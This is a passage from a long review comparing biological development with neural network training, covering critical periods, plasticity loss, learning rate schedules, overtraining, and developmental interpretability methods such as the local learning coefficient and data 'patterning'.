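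Achille and colleagues had anticipated this explanation. They also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, and concluded that a falling rate could not be the whole cause. But the constant rate in their CIFAR-10 experiment was 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting rate and lower than the rate Pawlak's schedule reaches after 140 epochs. Their result shows that a critical period does not require a falling rate, but small steps could still have prevented recovery. The gap that remained after Pawlak's resets is better evidence of another cause.

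A high learning rate may also work by erasing what the network learned earlier. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some closed the gap after a warm start. In those runs, the final weights correlated little with the weights from the first round, and training took about as long as a fresh start. Ash and Adams found a better remedy, "shrink and perturb", which multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round. This closes the gap while keeping much of what the network has learned, and training is still faster than from scratch.

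Resetting particular weights can also restore a lost ability to learn. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained language models on plain text for varying lengths of time before adding passages of repeated tokens. The longer the delay, the longer the models took to acquire the ability that these passages teach, and past a certain point they never acquired it. Their loss on held-out text kept falling smoothly, so it did not reveal the problem. Randomizing the weights that determine where attention heads attend restored the ability to learn in six of six runs, while randomizing the weights that determine what the heads copy restored it in none of six. This is the closest counterpart to reopening a critical period in the brain, because it targets a particular part of the system, but it also discards what training had stored in those weights.

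### Two studies of a forgotten language

People usually find it harder to learn a second language after early childhood. Adults who stop hearing their first language tend to keep it, but children can lose it. Researchers disagree about whether the brain's maturation causes these effects or whether learning one language makes the brain less able to change.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the second explanation on text models. Some models learned German or Finnish first and then English, with 600 million tokens per language and six passes through each. Others alternated between the two languages from the start. If learning a first language made it harder to learn a second, the models that started English later should have done worse in English than those that alternated,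 but they did as well or better. When the order was reversed, the models lost almost all of their ability in English after switching to German or Finnish.

The team could produce the human pattern only by reducing plasticity deliberately. When the second language began, they changed the loss to

L(w) = L₂(w) + λR(w),

where L₂ is the loss on the second language and R is a penalty that grows as weights move away from their values after the first. The penalty is largest for weights with high Fisher information. With a large λ, the models kept their first language but learned little of the second. Since the penalty directly opposes change, this result is close to what one would expect from the formula. It shows that lower plasticity is sufficient for both effects, but not that human brains work this way.

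Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their main result. They restarted the learning rate when the second language began, as is standard in fine-tuning, and this may have made the models more plastic. Pawlak's experiments make that a serious possibility.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated the change of language in international adoption, when children move to a new country and stop hearing their birth language. They trained speech recognition models on one language, such as German, and then switched abruptly to another, such as French. The learning rate rose for the first 12,000 updates and then stayed constant. In most experiments the switch came after 8,400 updates, so the models learned the second language mostly at higher learning rates than the first. A falling learning rate therefore cannot explain why the models retained anything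 of the first language.

By ordinary measures, the model retained no German after learning French. Its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it scored on scrambled audio, and its accuracy on French reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French. But in its four lowest layers, its representations of German speech were still somewhat closer to a German model's than the French-only model's were. When trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a model that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from early exposure to German specifically, not to a second language in general. Replacing the lowest layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing other layers did.

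The two studies seem to disagree, but they measured different things:

| | Constantinescu and colleagues | Plantinga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Recorded speech |
| Learning rate after the switch | Restarted, then falling | Rising at first, then constant |
| Main measures | Final skill in both languages | Final skill, internal similarity and speed of relearning |
| Skill in the second language | Not reduced by learning it late, but below that of English-only models | Almost the same as with that language alone |
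| First language | Almost entirely forgotten | Forgotten in use, but faster to relearn |

In both studies, the models lost nearly all their measured ability in the first language. The speech models became as good at the second language as a model trained on it alone. The text models stayed below that level, but training them on the second language from the start did not help. Constantinescu and colleagues did not look for hidden traces, so their models may have had them too. A third study, *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025), tested how well speech models told similar sounds apart. Models that started the second language later generally did as well or better at it, and models trained longer on the first language forgot more of it. Both results are the opposite of the human pattern. The contrast between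 the other two studies is therefore unlikely to be due to one using speech and the other text.

Plantinga and colleagues conclude that critical-period effects can arise from learning alone, because higher layers come to depend on the lower ones. Their traces are good evidence that early experience can have lasting effects without a loss of plasticity, but weaker evidence of a critical period, which also requires that the same experience has less effect later. To test this, a researcher could train one model on German at the start and another on the same amount of German midway through its French training. If both relearned German equally fast after the same amount of further French, the traces would reflect ordinary memory rather than a critical period.

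### A shared pattern with several causes

The shared name "critical period" is justified as a description of a pattern seen in both kittens and image networks, where an early deficit can do lasting harm that a late one does not. The pattern is not general, since it did not appear in the language models' final skills or in the grid task with enough data. Some researchers also use the name more loosely. *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the early epochs in which techniques such as adding altered copies of images still improve a network, a use that doesn't require a deficit or lasting damage.

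The evidence does not support a single shared cause. Competition is the best candidate, because closing one eye does more harm than closing both, and the linear network reproduced Guillery's result. Competition explains why one pathway wins, but not why the critical period ends. In the linear network, learning stops when no error remains, and new errors start it again. In an adult mouse, closing an eye changes the input, but the cortex responds to that change much more strongly after researchers remove the perineuronal nets.

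A falling learning rate resembles perineuronal nets more closely, since both limit how much new experience can change the system. But engineers usually fix the learning rate schedule in advance, regardless of the data the network receives, while an animal's critical period depends partly on its experience. Animals raised in the dark, for example, have a longer one. A researcher who finds a critical period in a network should therefore first check whether the learning rate schedule caused it. The clean training after an early deficit should use the same learning rates, as well as the same number of epochs, as the clean training after a late deficit.

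## Training has no fixed endpoint

The learning rate schedule can also make the end of a training run look like the end of an animal's growth. Whether training really has an end depends on what "endpoint" means. It can mean:

- a state that a system reaches and holds, as an adult mouse keeps the same arrangement of organs for most of its life;
- a state that it returns to after a disturbance, as the mouse's skin closes over a cut;
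- the moment when someone stops the process, as when an embryologist opens an egg on day 6.

Many animals reach a form that they both hold and restore. The pretraining of a language model usually ends only because someone stops it.

### More data never completes the process

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the final losses of language models that differed in size and amount of data:

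L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

Doubling D multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82, so each doubling removes about 18% of the loss that more data could still remove. The team trained its Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the term is 0.163. It falls to 0.134 after one doubling and 0.111 after two. Halving it takes about 12 times as much data, and no finite amount brings it to zero.

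The exponent is uncertain. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), rejects the original parameter values, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives an exponent of 0.353 for a different dataset, which would remove about 22% per doubling. The conclusion is the same for any positive exponent. But the formula was fitted to runs of limited length, so it is stronger evidence that those runs were unfinished than that no run could ever finish.

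Hoffmann and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. The usual rule of thumb from their work is about 20 tokens per weight. Reaching that ratio does not complete a model's training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models for much longer because they are cheap to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

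### Settling and recovering

A network's weights can keep changing after its loss levels off. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), some measures of the network's behavior can settle into a stable statistical pattern even when the weights do not converge.

Networks also recover only partly from a disturbance. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), researchers disturbed the weights of small networks after 4,000 epochs and continued training. The disturbed copies did not fully return to the weights of the undisturbed ones. One possible reason is that good solutions form a continuous region, so training can restore a low loss without restoring the same weights. Healing in animals is somewhat similar, since a healed wound does not contain the original cells.

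The difference is larger once training stops. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. A frozen network holds its state only because nothing changes it. It has no process for repairing damaged weights, while an adult animal heals without outside help.

### How a falling learning rate imitates maturity

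Adding noise to the earlier example of a single weight w with the loss ½hw² shows why training seems to finish when the learning rate falls. If each batch adds a random error ξ, with mean zero and variance σ², to the gradient, each update is

w(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · w(t) − ηξ.

The weight approaches the minimum and then keeps jumping around it. Its average loss settles at

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)).

With h and σ both equal to 1, this is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Lowering the rate therefore produces a quick final improvement. At a rate of zero, the weight stops changing, whatever the gradient is. The schedule produces both the improvement and the stop, although the loss curve looks like that of a process reaching its natural end.

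Language models show the same improvement. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on several learning rate schedules. The final loss was higher with a constant rate than with the best schedule that lowered the rate, by 0.071 for the smaller model and 0.127 for the larger.

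A falling learning rate also changes the solution. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined checkpoints of two models whose developers had kept the rate constant until a final decay phase. To estimate sharpness, they made small random changes to the weights and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The estimate stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. A researcher who didn't know the schedule might mistake this rise for a late developmental stage.

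Rofin and colleagues say that they cannot strictly claim a causal link. Yano and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the learning rate schedule themselves. In their smaller model, solutions were two to three times as sharp with a falling learning rate as with a constant one.

Engineers also often have to choose the length of a run before it starts, because the learning rate schedule depends on it. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along a curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run, because the rate was still too high when training stopped.

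### What happens past the usual stopping point

In 2022, Power and colleagues described "grokking" in small networks. The networks learned their training examples almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones until, much later in training, they abruptly began to get the new ones right. Anyone who had stopped training when accuracy on the training examples leveled off would have missed the change.

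In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on a subset of the MNIST digits, without weight decay, and continued long after it had fitted its training examples, which it did by 100,000 updates. Its accuracy on new digits peaked near 1 million updates and had dropped to about 50% by 10 million, while its training accuracy remained perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, collapsed similarly. Adding weight decay reduced the drop in the digit network. These networks were trained repeatedly on a small dataset, so the result may not apply to language models.

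Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder. This loss of plasticity can be avoided. Penalizing large weights allowed the network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks, and resetting a few little-used units at each step worked even better.

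Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before the next. After every cycle, the team trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, and the smaller ones did so earlier. The team estimated the onset as

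T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For 1 billion weights the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range of the experiments.

The three smallest models tested on a constant mixture of the languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes in the data cannot be the only cause. A falling learning rate cannot explain the loss either, because the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. But the effect was small, and the team found no single internal change that explained it.

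### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

A model can improve throughout pretraining and still become a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. A version with 7 billion weights did not decline in this way up to 3 trillion tokens.

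The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights for different lengths of time and lowered the rate to zero in every run. The same amount of random noise added to the weights did more damage to models that had trained longer.

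Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate, not to the number of tokens alone. In one of their models, fine-tuning caused much more forgetting just after the rate began to fall than before. But Springer and colleagues trained all their small models until the rate reached zero, and the amount of training still mattered. Longer runs also include more updates at low rates, so the evidence does not fully separate the two causes.

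Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, while Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic. They disagree partly because one team measured how quickly a model learns something new and the other measured how much it forgets while doing so. A model could do badly on either measure without doing badly on the other.

### Whether later training is the same process

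Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining use new data and often a new learning rate schedule. Reinforcement learning also trains the model to maximize a reward instead of predicting text. Because of these differences, pretraining can be seen as a separate process that ends before later training begins.

However, later training starts from the same weights, and its results depend on how pretraining went. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, note that developers often treat the phases as separate, sometimes with different teams, and choose pretraining settings by the loss at the end of pretraining. Their experiments, along with those of Yano and colleagues and of Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that these settings are not always the best for the final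 model:

| Setting varied in pretraining | Best for pretraining loss | Best for fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate schedule, 8 billion weights | Falling to zero | Constant | Yano and colleagues |
| Length of the final decay phase, 60 million weights | 20% of the run | 5% of the run | Watts and colleagues |
| Weight decay, 1 billion weights, 140 tokens per weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | Han and colleagues |

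Yano and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, measured performance on tasks after fine-tuning, while Watts and colleagues measured how much a model forgot for a given amount of new learning. Some gains were small, such as the 1.1-point improvement in average score from the constant rate in the 8-billion-weight model. Still, all three results suggest that the network with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best one to train further.

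It is therefore more accurate to treat the phases as one history in which the loss function changes. That history can also branch, because developers often make several models from one pretrained checkpoint. Bich and Skillings discuss a similar problem in armadillos, whose embryos almost always split into four identical ones. They ask whether each animal's development began at fertilization or at the split. For a fine-tuned model, the most useful starting point depends on what someone wants to know. Someone explaining where a circuit came from has to include pretraining, while someone measuring the effect of a reward can start at the checkpoint.

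### Biology's objection to the adult as a target

The contrast with embryos assumes that an animal's development has an endpoint, and some biologists deny this. *Defining Development, if Possible* (Minelli, 2021) criticizes "adultocentrism", the habit of treating development as the path from egg to adult. This view gives development a purpose, and it does not fit many organisms. Minelli adds that "adult" combines two ideas, an organism that can reproduce and one that keeps its form until it ages or dies. These do not always occur together. The axolotl, a salamander, can reproduce while still in its larval form.

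Bich and Skillings argue that an organism has to stay alive at every point of its life cycle, so its early forms are not just steps toward the adult. A tadpole's tail matters as much as a frog's legs. Mayflies spend only a small part of their lives as adults, and lose the ability to feed when they reach that stage.

Many organisms also never stop producing new tissue. A tree keeps adding shoots, leaves and roots from regions of dividing cells at its tips. Planarian flatworms replace their cells throughout life, growing when they have food and shrinking when they starve. Biologists use the term "indeterminate growth" for growth without a set final size.

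Others defend a narrower use of the word "development". *The Boundaries of Development* (Pradeu, Laplane and colleagues, 2011) introduces a collection of articles in which five contributors find it unsatisfactory to say that development lasts a whole lifetime, and three defend the idea. Pradeu, Laplane and colleagues point out that if development means any change in an organism, it lasts until death almost by definition. The dispute is over whether the early stages are special. One of the five, Michel Vervoort, argues that they are, because regeneration in adults involves some processes that early development does not.

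### What "mature" and "late" can mean for a network

Some organisms also lack a fixed endpoint, so having one does not distinguish all organisms from networks. A flatworm has no final size, yet it restores its form after an injury. A tree has no set time to stop growing, but its tissues and surroundings determine how fast it grows. A smaller difference is that the end of an animal's growth reflects something about the animal, whereas the end of pretraining mostly reflects the developers' budget and schedule.

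The term "mature model" is therefore misleading unless it comes with a criterion. It could mean that the learning rate has reached zero, that the loss has fallen below a stated value, or that a particular circuit has formed. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a model trained at a constant learning rate may have every circuit a researcher is looking for and still have a higher loss than one whose learning rate has fallen.

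"Late stage" has a similar problem when it means late in the planned run. Update 100,000 is about 70% of the way through a run of 143,000 updates but only 7% of the way through one ten times as long. With a cosine schedule, the two runs would also have different learning rates at that update, even with the same seed and data. Researchers should instead report the number of tokens, the learning rate and the loss, or define the stage by the structures that have formed in the network, as embryologists do for chick embryos.

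Researchers can test whether a late change comes from longer training or from the falling learning rate by training copies of a network from the same checkpoint, saved while the rate was constant. One copy keeps that rate, while the others begin lowering it at different updates, and all receive the same data. The falling rate is the likely cause only if the timing of the change shifts with the start of the decay and the change never appears at a constant rate.

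## What developmental vocabulary predicted and what it renamed

The most developed proposal for defining stages by measuring the network itself uses the shape of the loss around each checkpoint. Like any borrowed term, "stage" is useful if it gives a prediction that was stated in advance, that ordinary learning theory did not already imply, and that came from biology rather than from the mathematics used alongside it.

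### Stages from the shape of the loss

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided the training of two small transformers into stages. One was a language model with about 3 million weights, the design the embryology study later used. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to predict the values of a linear function from examples in its input.

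The team tracked the local learning coefficient, λ. Take all the sets of weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's own by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², the region where the loss is below ε is a disk with area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², changing the weights by equal and opposite amounts leaves the loss unchanged. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A low λ means that the data constrain the weights only loosely, and in this sense the solution is simple. To estimate λ, a program samples weights near a checkpoint and measures how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's.

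The estimate rose and fell over training, with brief plateaus in between. Hoogland and colleagues used the plateaus as boundaries, which gave five stages for the language model:

| Updates | What the team found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use their positions |
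| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and completed the induction circuit |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

The stretches between plateaus were expected to contain real changes in the network, and four of the five did. Training with other seeds gave similar divisions. The result is more than relabeling because λ is calculated without reference to token sequences or attention heads.

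However, the expectation was loose because it did not specify which change would occur in which stage. The team also looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and with enough measurements, some change will turn up in almost any interval. The boundaries also miss some preparation, since the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the stages are universal, and they leave it to future work to show that changes in λ cause changes in structure.

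Biology contributed little to the method. Hoogland and colleagues cite the embryologist Waddington and the mathematician René Thom on how the shape of a landscape can produce stages. The post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* lists stem cell differentiation as an example of stagewise development and explains that the same mathematics applies to training. If so, the prediction comes from the mathematics, which also applies to embryos. The rule of dividing training at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics, through the free energy formula F ≈ nL + λ log n.

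Learning theory can also predict stages without λ. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to complete sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Parley calculated the loss a model could reach using only the last few tokens, then using successively higher levels of the grammar. The trained networks' loss leveled off near each of these values in turn. The stages followed from the statistics of the data, and the calculation predicted the loss at each one, which no biological comparison has done.

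### Two meanings of "phase transition"

The 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability predicted phase transitions between stages. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state at a critical value, as when water freezes. In work on neural networks, the term often means only that the loss curve is S-shaped, with a steep section between two flat ones. Skeptics have asked whether the term ever means more than that in realistic networks.

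An S-shaped curve is easy to produce. In the simplified model of competing pathways, a single two-layer pathway learns a feature of strength 1 according to da/dt = 2a(1 − a), where a is its contribution so far. If a starts at 0.01 and the loss is ½(1 − a)², the values are:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Loss | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

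The same smooth rule applies throughout training. Learning starts slowly because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, and both weights are small at first. Induction heads also depend on another component, so their sudden appearance could have a similar cause.

Defenders of the term distinguish two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, training lingers near one point where the gradient is zero and then moves toward another. The example above is of this kind, since the gradient is zero when both weights are zero. In a Bayesian transition, which is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, the region with the lowest free energy changes once the number of examples passes a critical value.

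The two kinds of transition need not coincide. With enough data, though, a dynamical transition should have a Bayesian counterpart if the later solution has a lower loss and a higher λ. Researchers can test this because they can estimate both quantities. Hoogland and colleagues cite an experiment on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. In the experiment, Bayesian learning and ordinary training both switched abruptly between solutions, and the estimate of λ changed suddenly at the same time.

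The language model's third stage does not fit this pattern, because λ fell. Suppose an earlier solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 30, and a later one has L = 0.49 and λ = 10. The later solution has the lower free energy for any number of examples above one, so there is no critical number of examples at which a Bayesian learner would switch from one to the other. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the theory of simplified linear networks, which learn increasingly complex approximations, doesn't predict a fall in complexity either. They call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

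The strict sense of "phase transition" led to a testable expectation that has some support in small models, while the loose sense only describes a curve.

### The same geometry in a billion-weight model

If the shape of the loss reveals when a mechanism forms, it should change along with the importance of the parts involved. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, using the task of choosing the right closing bracket in artificial strings such as ( [ ] ). They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components. Then, for each of the model's 144 components, they measured how sharply the predictions changed when its weights shifted slightly and how much the predictions changed when its output was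 removed.

The two measurements tended to change together between checkpoints, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the team compared each component's geometry with the median effect of removal across the whole model. Much of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that all the components share, so it is poor evidence about when a particular circuit forms. Another measure, the effect of scaling a component's output very slightly, closely followed that component's own importance. This is less surprising, since slight scaling is a mild version of removal.

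At the final checkpoint, estimates of λ ranked the individual components much as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, but Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text, so the model may use other components there. They also found that the standard sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so estimates from those samples do not describe the neighborhood of the trained network. The team avoided this problem by restricting the samples to weights that preserved the predictions. Anyone who uses λ to define stages in a large model would need a similar check.

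### Choosing data to produce a structure

A more demanding test of developmental ideas is to control what forms. Wang and Murfet gave the name "patterning" to a method that starts from a desired change in a network and calculates what change in the training data should produce it. The method relies on susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small shifts in the data. Let χ be a table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in how much each kind of data counts, and dμ the response of the measured parts. Then

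dμ = χ dh, and in reverse dh = χ⁺ dμ.

χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. Suppose one extra unit of text A raises a measured quantity by 3 and one extra unit of text B raises it by 4. Many combinations would raise it by 1. The smallest, by sum of squares, is 0.12 units of A and 0.16 of B, which raises it by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

Wang and Murfet applied this to the induction circuit in the small language model. The second principal component of the susceptibilities separates induction tokens, which continue a repeated sequence, from the rest, so the formula prescribes changing how much those tokens count toward the loss. In four sets of four models, the strongest induction tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as in ordinary training.

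With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of two and four, they formed sooner and matched repeated sequences more strongly. The ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. As a side effect, a weight of zero also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

Wang and Murfet correctly predicted this in advance, but the prediction was fairly safe, because anyone who knew what induction heads do would have expected the same direction of change. Induction heads reduce the loss on repeated sequences, so if the repeated tokens stop counting toward the loss, the gradient no longer reinforces the circuit.

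For the fin experiments, Wang and Murfet looked at the plot from the embryology study and edited the text by hand, without using the formula. When they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, the tokens of the spacing fin spread out toward the tail. To grow a new fin, they gave each closing curly bracket in the text a 50% chance of becoming a run of random length, up to 50 brackets. The new fin ordered these tokens by the number of brackets before them. Producing a structure on demand is better evidence of control than destroying one. Still, the expectation was only that a model learns to tell long runs apart if its training text contains them, which does not depend on fish anatomy.

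### Selecting one of two algorithms

The parentheses task was a harder test, because the labels in the data favored neither outcome. Transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as ) ) ( (. A model could therefore classify the remaining strings perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule a model learned, since it is near 1 for nesting and near 0 for counting.

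Both rules achieve zero training loss, so only λ differs in the free energy formula. The odds in favor of the rule with the lower λ are roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference in λ between the rules. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other, and planned to add more of them to the training data.

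Their measurements picked out two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and for much of their length they have had more closing than opening parentheses so far. Both rules reject both kinds. The team trained 100 models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Expected effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
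|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | Rises for counting | Falls for both, and most for nesting | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count, as predicted. With more almost-equal strings, more models learned nesting, but this happened because the added strings made nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet had expected them to make counting more complex. They suggest that the formula may have failed because it assumes very small changes in the data.

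This is the developmental research program's most impressive prediction so far. An informal argument gives the same directions, at least in hindsight. An almost-nested string goes wrong only at the end, where the surplus closing parentheses appear, so it offers practice in counting. An almost-equal string goes wrong earlier, in its order. But the method identified both kinds of string by measurement, so a researcher could use it where no informal argument is available.

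### Morphogens, lasers and reward models

Patterning uses the equations of linear response theory, a part of physics in which a susceptibility might describe how much a magnetic field magnetizes a material. Wang and Murfet compare their method both to morphogens and to coherent control, a technique in laser chemistry. Chemists first use weak light to find out which vibrations of a molecule respond, then drive those vibrations with strong pulses to break a chosen bond. Patterning follows almost the same procedure, measuring what the system is sensitive to and then pushing there, so the laser comparison explains the method better than the comparison to morphogens does.

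The morphogen comparison does add one expectation, which is that a small change to training could have a large effect if it comes at the right time. Wang and Murfet note that small changes in a cell's chemical surroundings can affect its fate in this way, but they did not test the idea in networks, because all their interventions began at the start of training. A researcher could give induction tokens extra weight for 1,000 updates at different points in a run, with the same learning rate each time, and check whether the effect is much larger in one window than in the others. In Dong's experiments, models that received passages of repeated tokens too late never acquired the associated ability, which suggests that timing could matter. If such a window exists, embryology would deserve some credit for prompting the search.

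Patterning has since worked on a much larger network, with even less connection to biology. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. Reward models tend to overrate answers that are long or heavily formatted. They calculated how heavily to weight each of 74,508 training examples, each a pair of answers with one marked as better, and retrained the model.

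Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. This tradeoff was intended, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A reweighting based on length alone did far worse. The same questions were also used to define the target, so improvement on them is weaker evidence than improvement on new questions would be. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

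There was also an unplanned drop of 44.1 points in accuracy on the easy comparisons for safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. The calculated weights also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family. This suggests that the weights capture something about the data and not just about one network.

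These results are good evidence that the mathematics can be useful at scale. But the team set out to change losses on groups of test questions, not any head or circuit, so "patterning" here no longer refers to the formation of a particular structure. Wang and colleagues explain the name using both developmental biology and lithography, the process for printing circuits on chips. If the name can come from either field without changing the predictions, it does not contribute to them.

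Simon and colleagues propose a division of labor that fits this pattern. They expect a "learning mechanics", modeled on physics, to provide falsifiable quantitative predictions about training, and they liken the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology. They also point out that researchers know the update rule and can record every weight and gradient during training. Embryologists often lack such equations. A concept like competence is valuable to them partly because it summarizes details they cannot yet calculate, and researchers who study networks have less need for such summaries.

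### What training history can reveal

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses an example from evolution to argue for studying training history. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each mother. The markings seem to help a mother tell her own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in her nest. This explains them better than camouflage, which European naturalists assumed was their purpose. Part of the evidence is historical, since birds with such markings lose them over generations after spreading to islands that have no brood parasites.

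Saphra's example from neural networks is attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads form in BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that removing them from a trained model does more damage than removing other heads. But across 25 models trained from different seeds, the strength of this structure did not correlate significantly with the loss or with grammatical ability. Someone who saw only this comparison might conclude that the structure is unimportant.

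But the training history suggests that the model's grammatical ability depends on the structure. In three further runs, the structure appeared abruptly around update 20,000, as the loss dropped steeply, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterward. Saphra and colleagues, led by Angelica Chen, then changed the training to promote or suppress the structure. Promoting it made both the structure and grammatical ability appear earlier, while suppressing it kept grammatical ability poor throughout training.

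The evidence is strong because the interventions worked in both directions. Interference with attention could explain why suppression harmed the model, but not why promotion made the ability appear earlier. The correlation may be missing because models that differ only in their seeds vary too little in this structure to show a difference in ability. However, promoting the structure did not improve the model in the long run, while suppressing it briefly at the start of training did.

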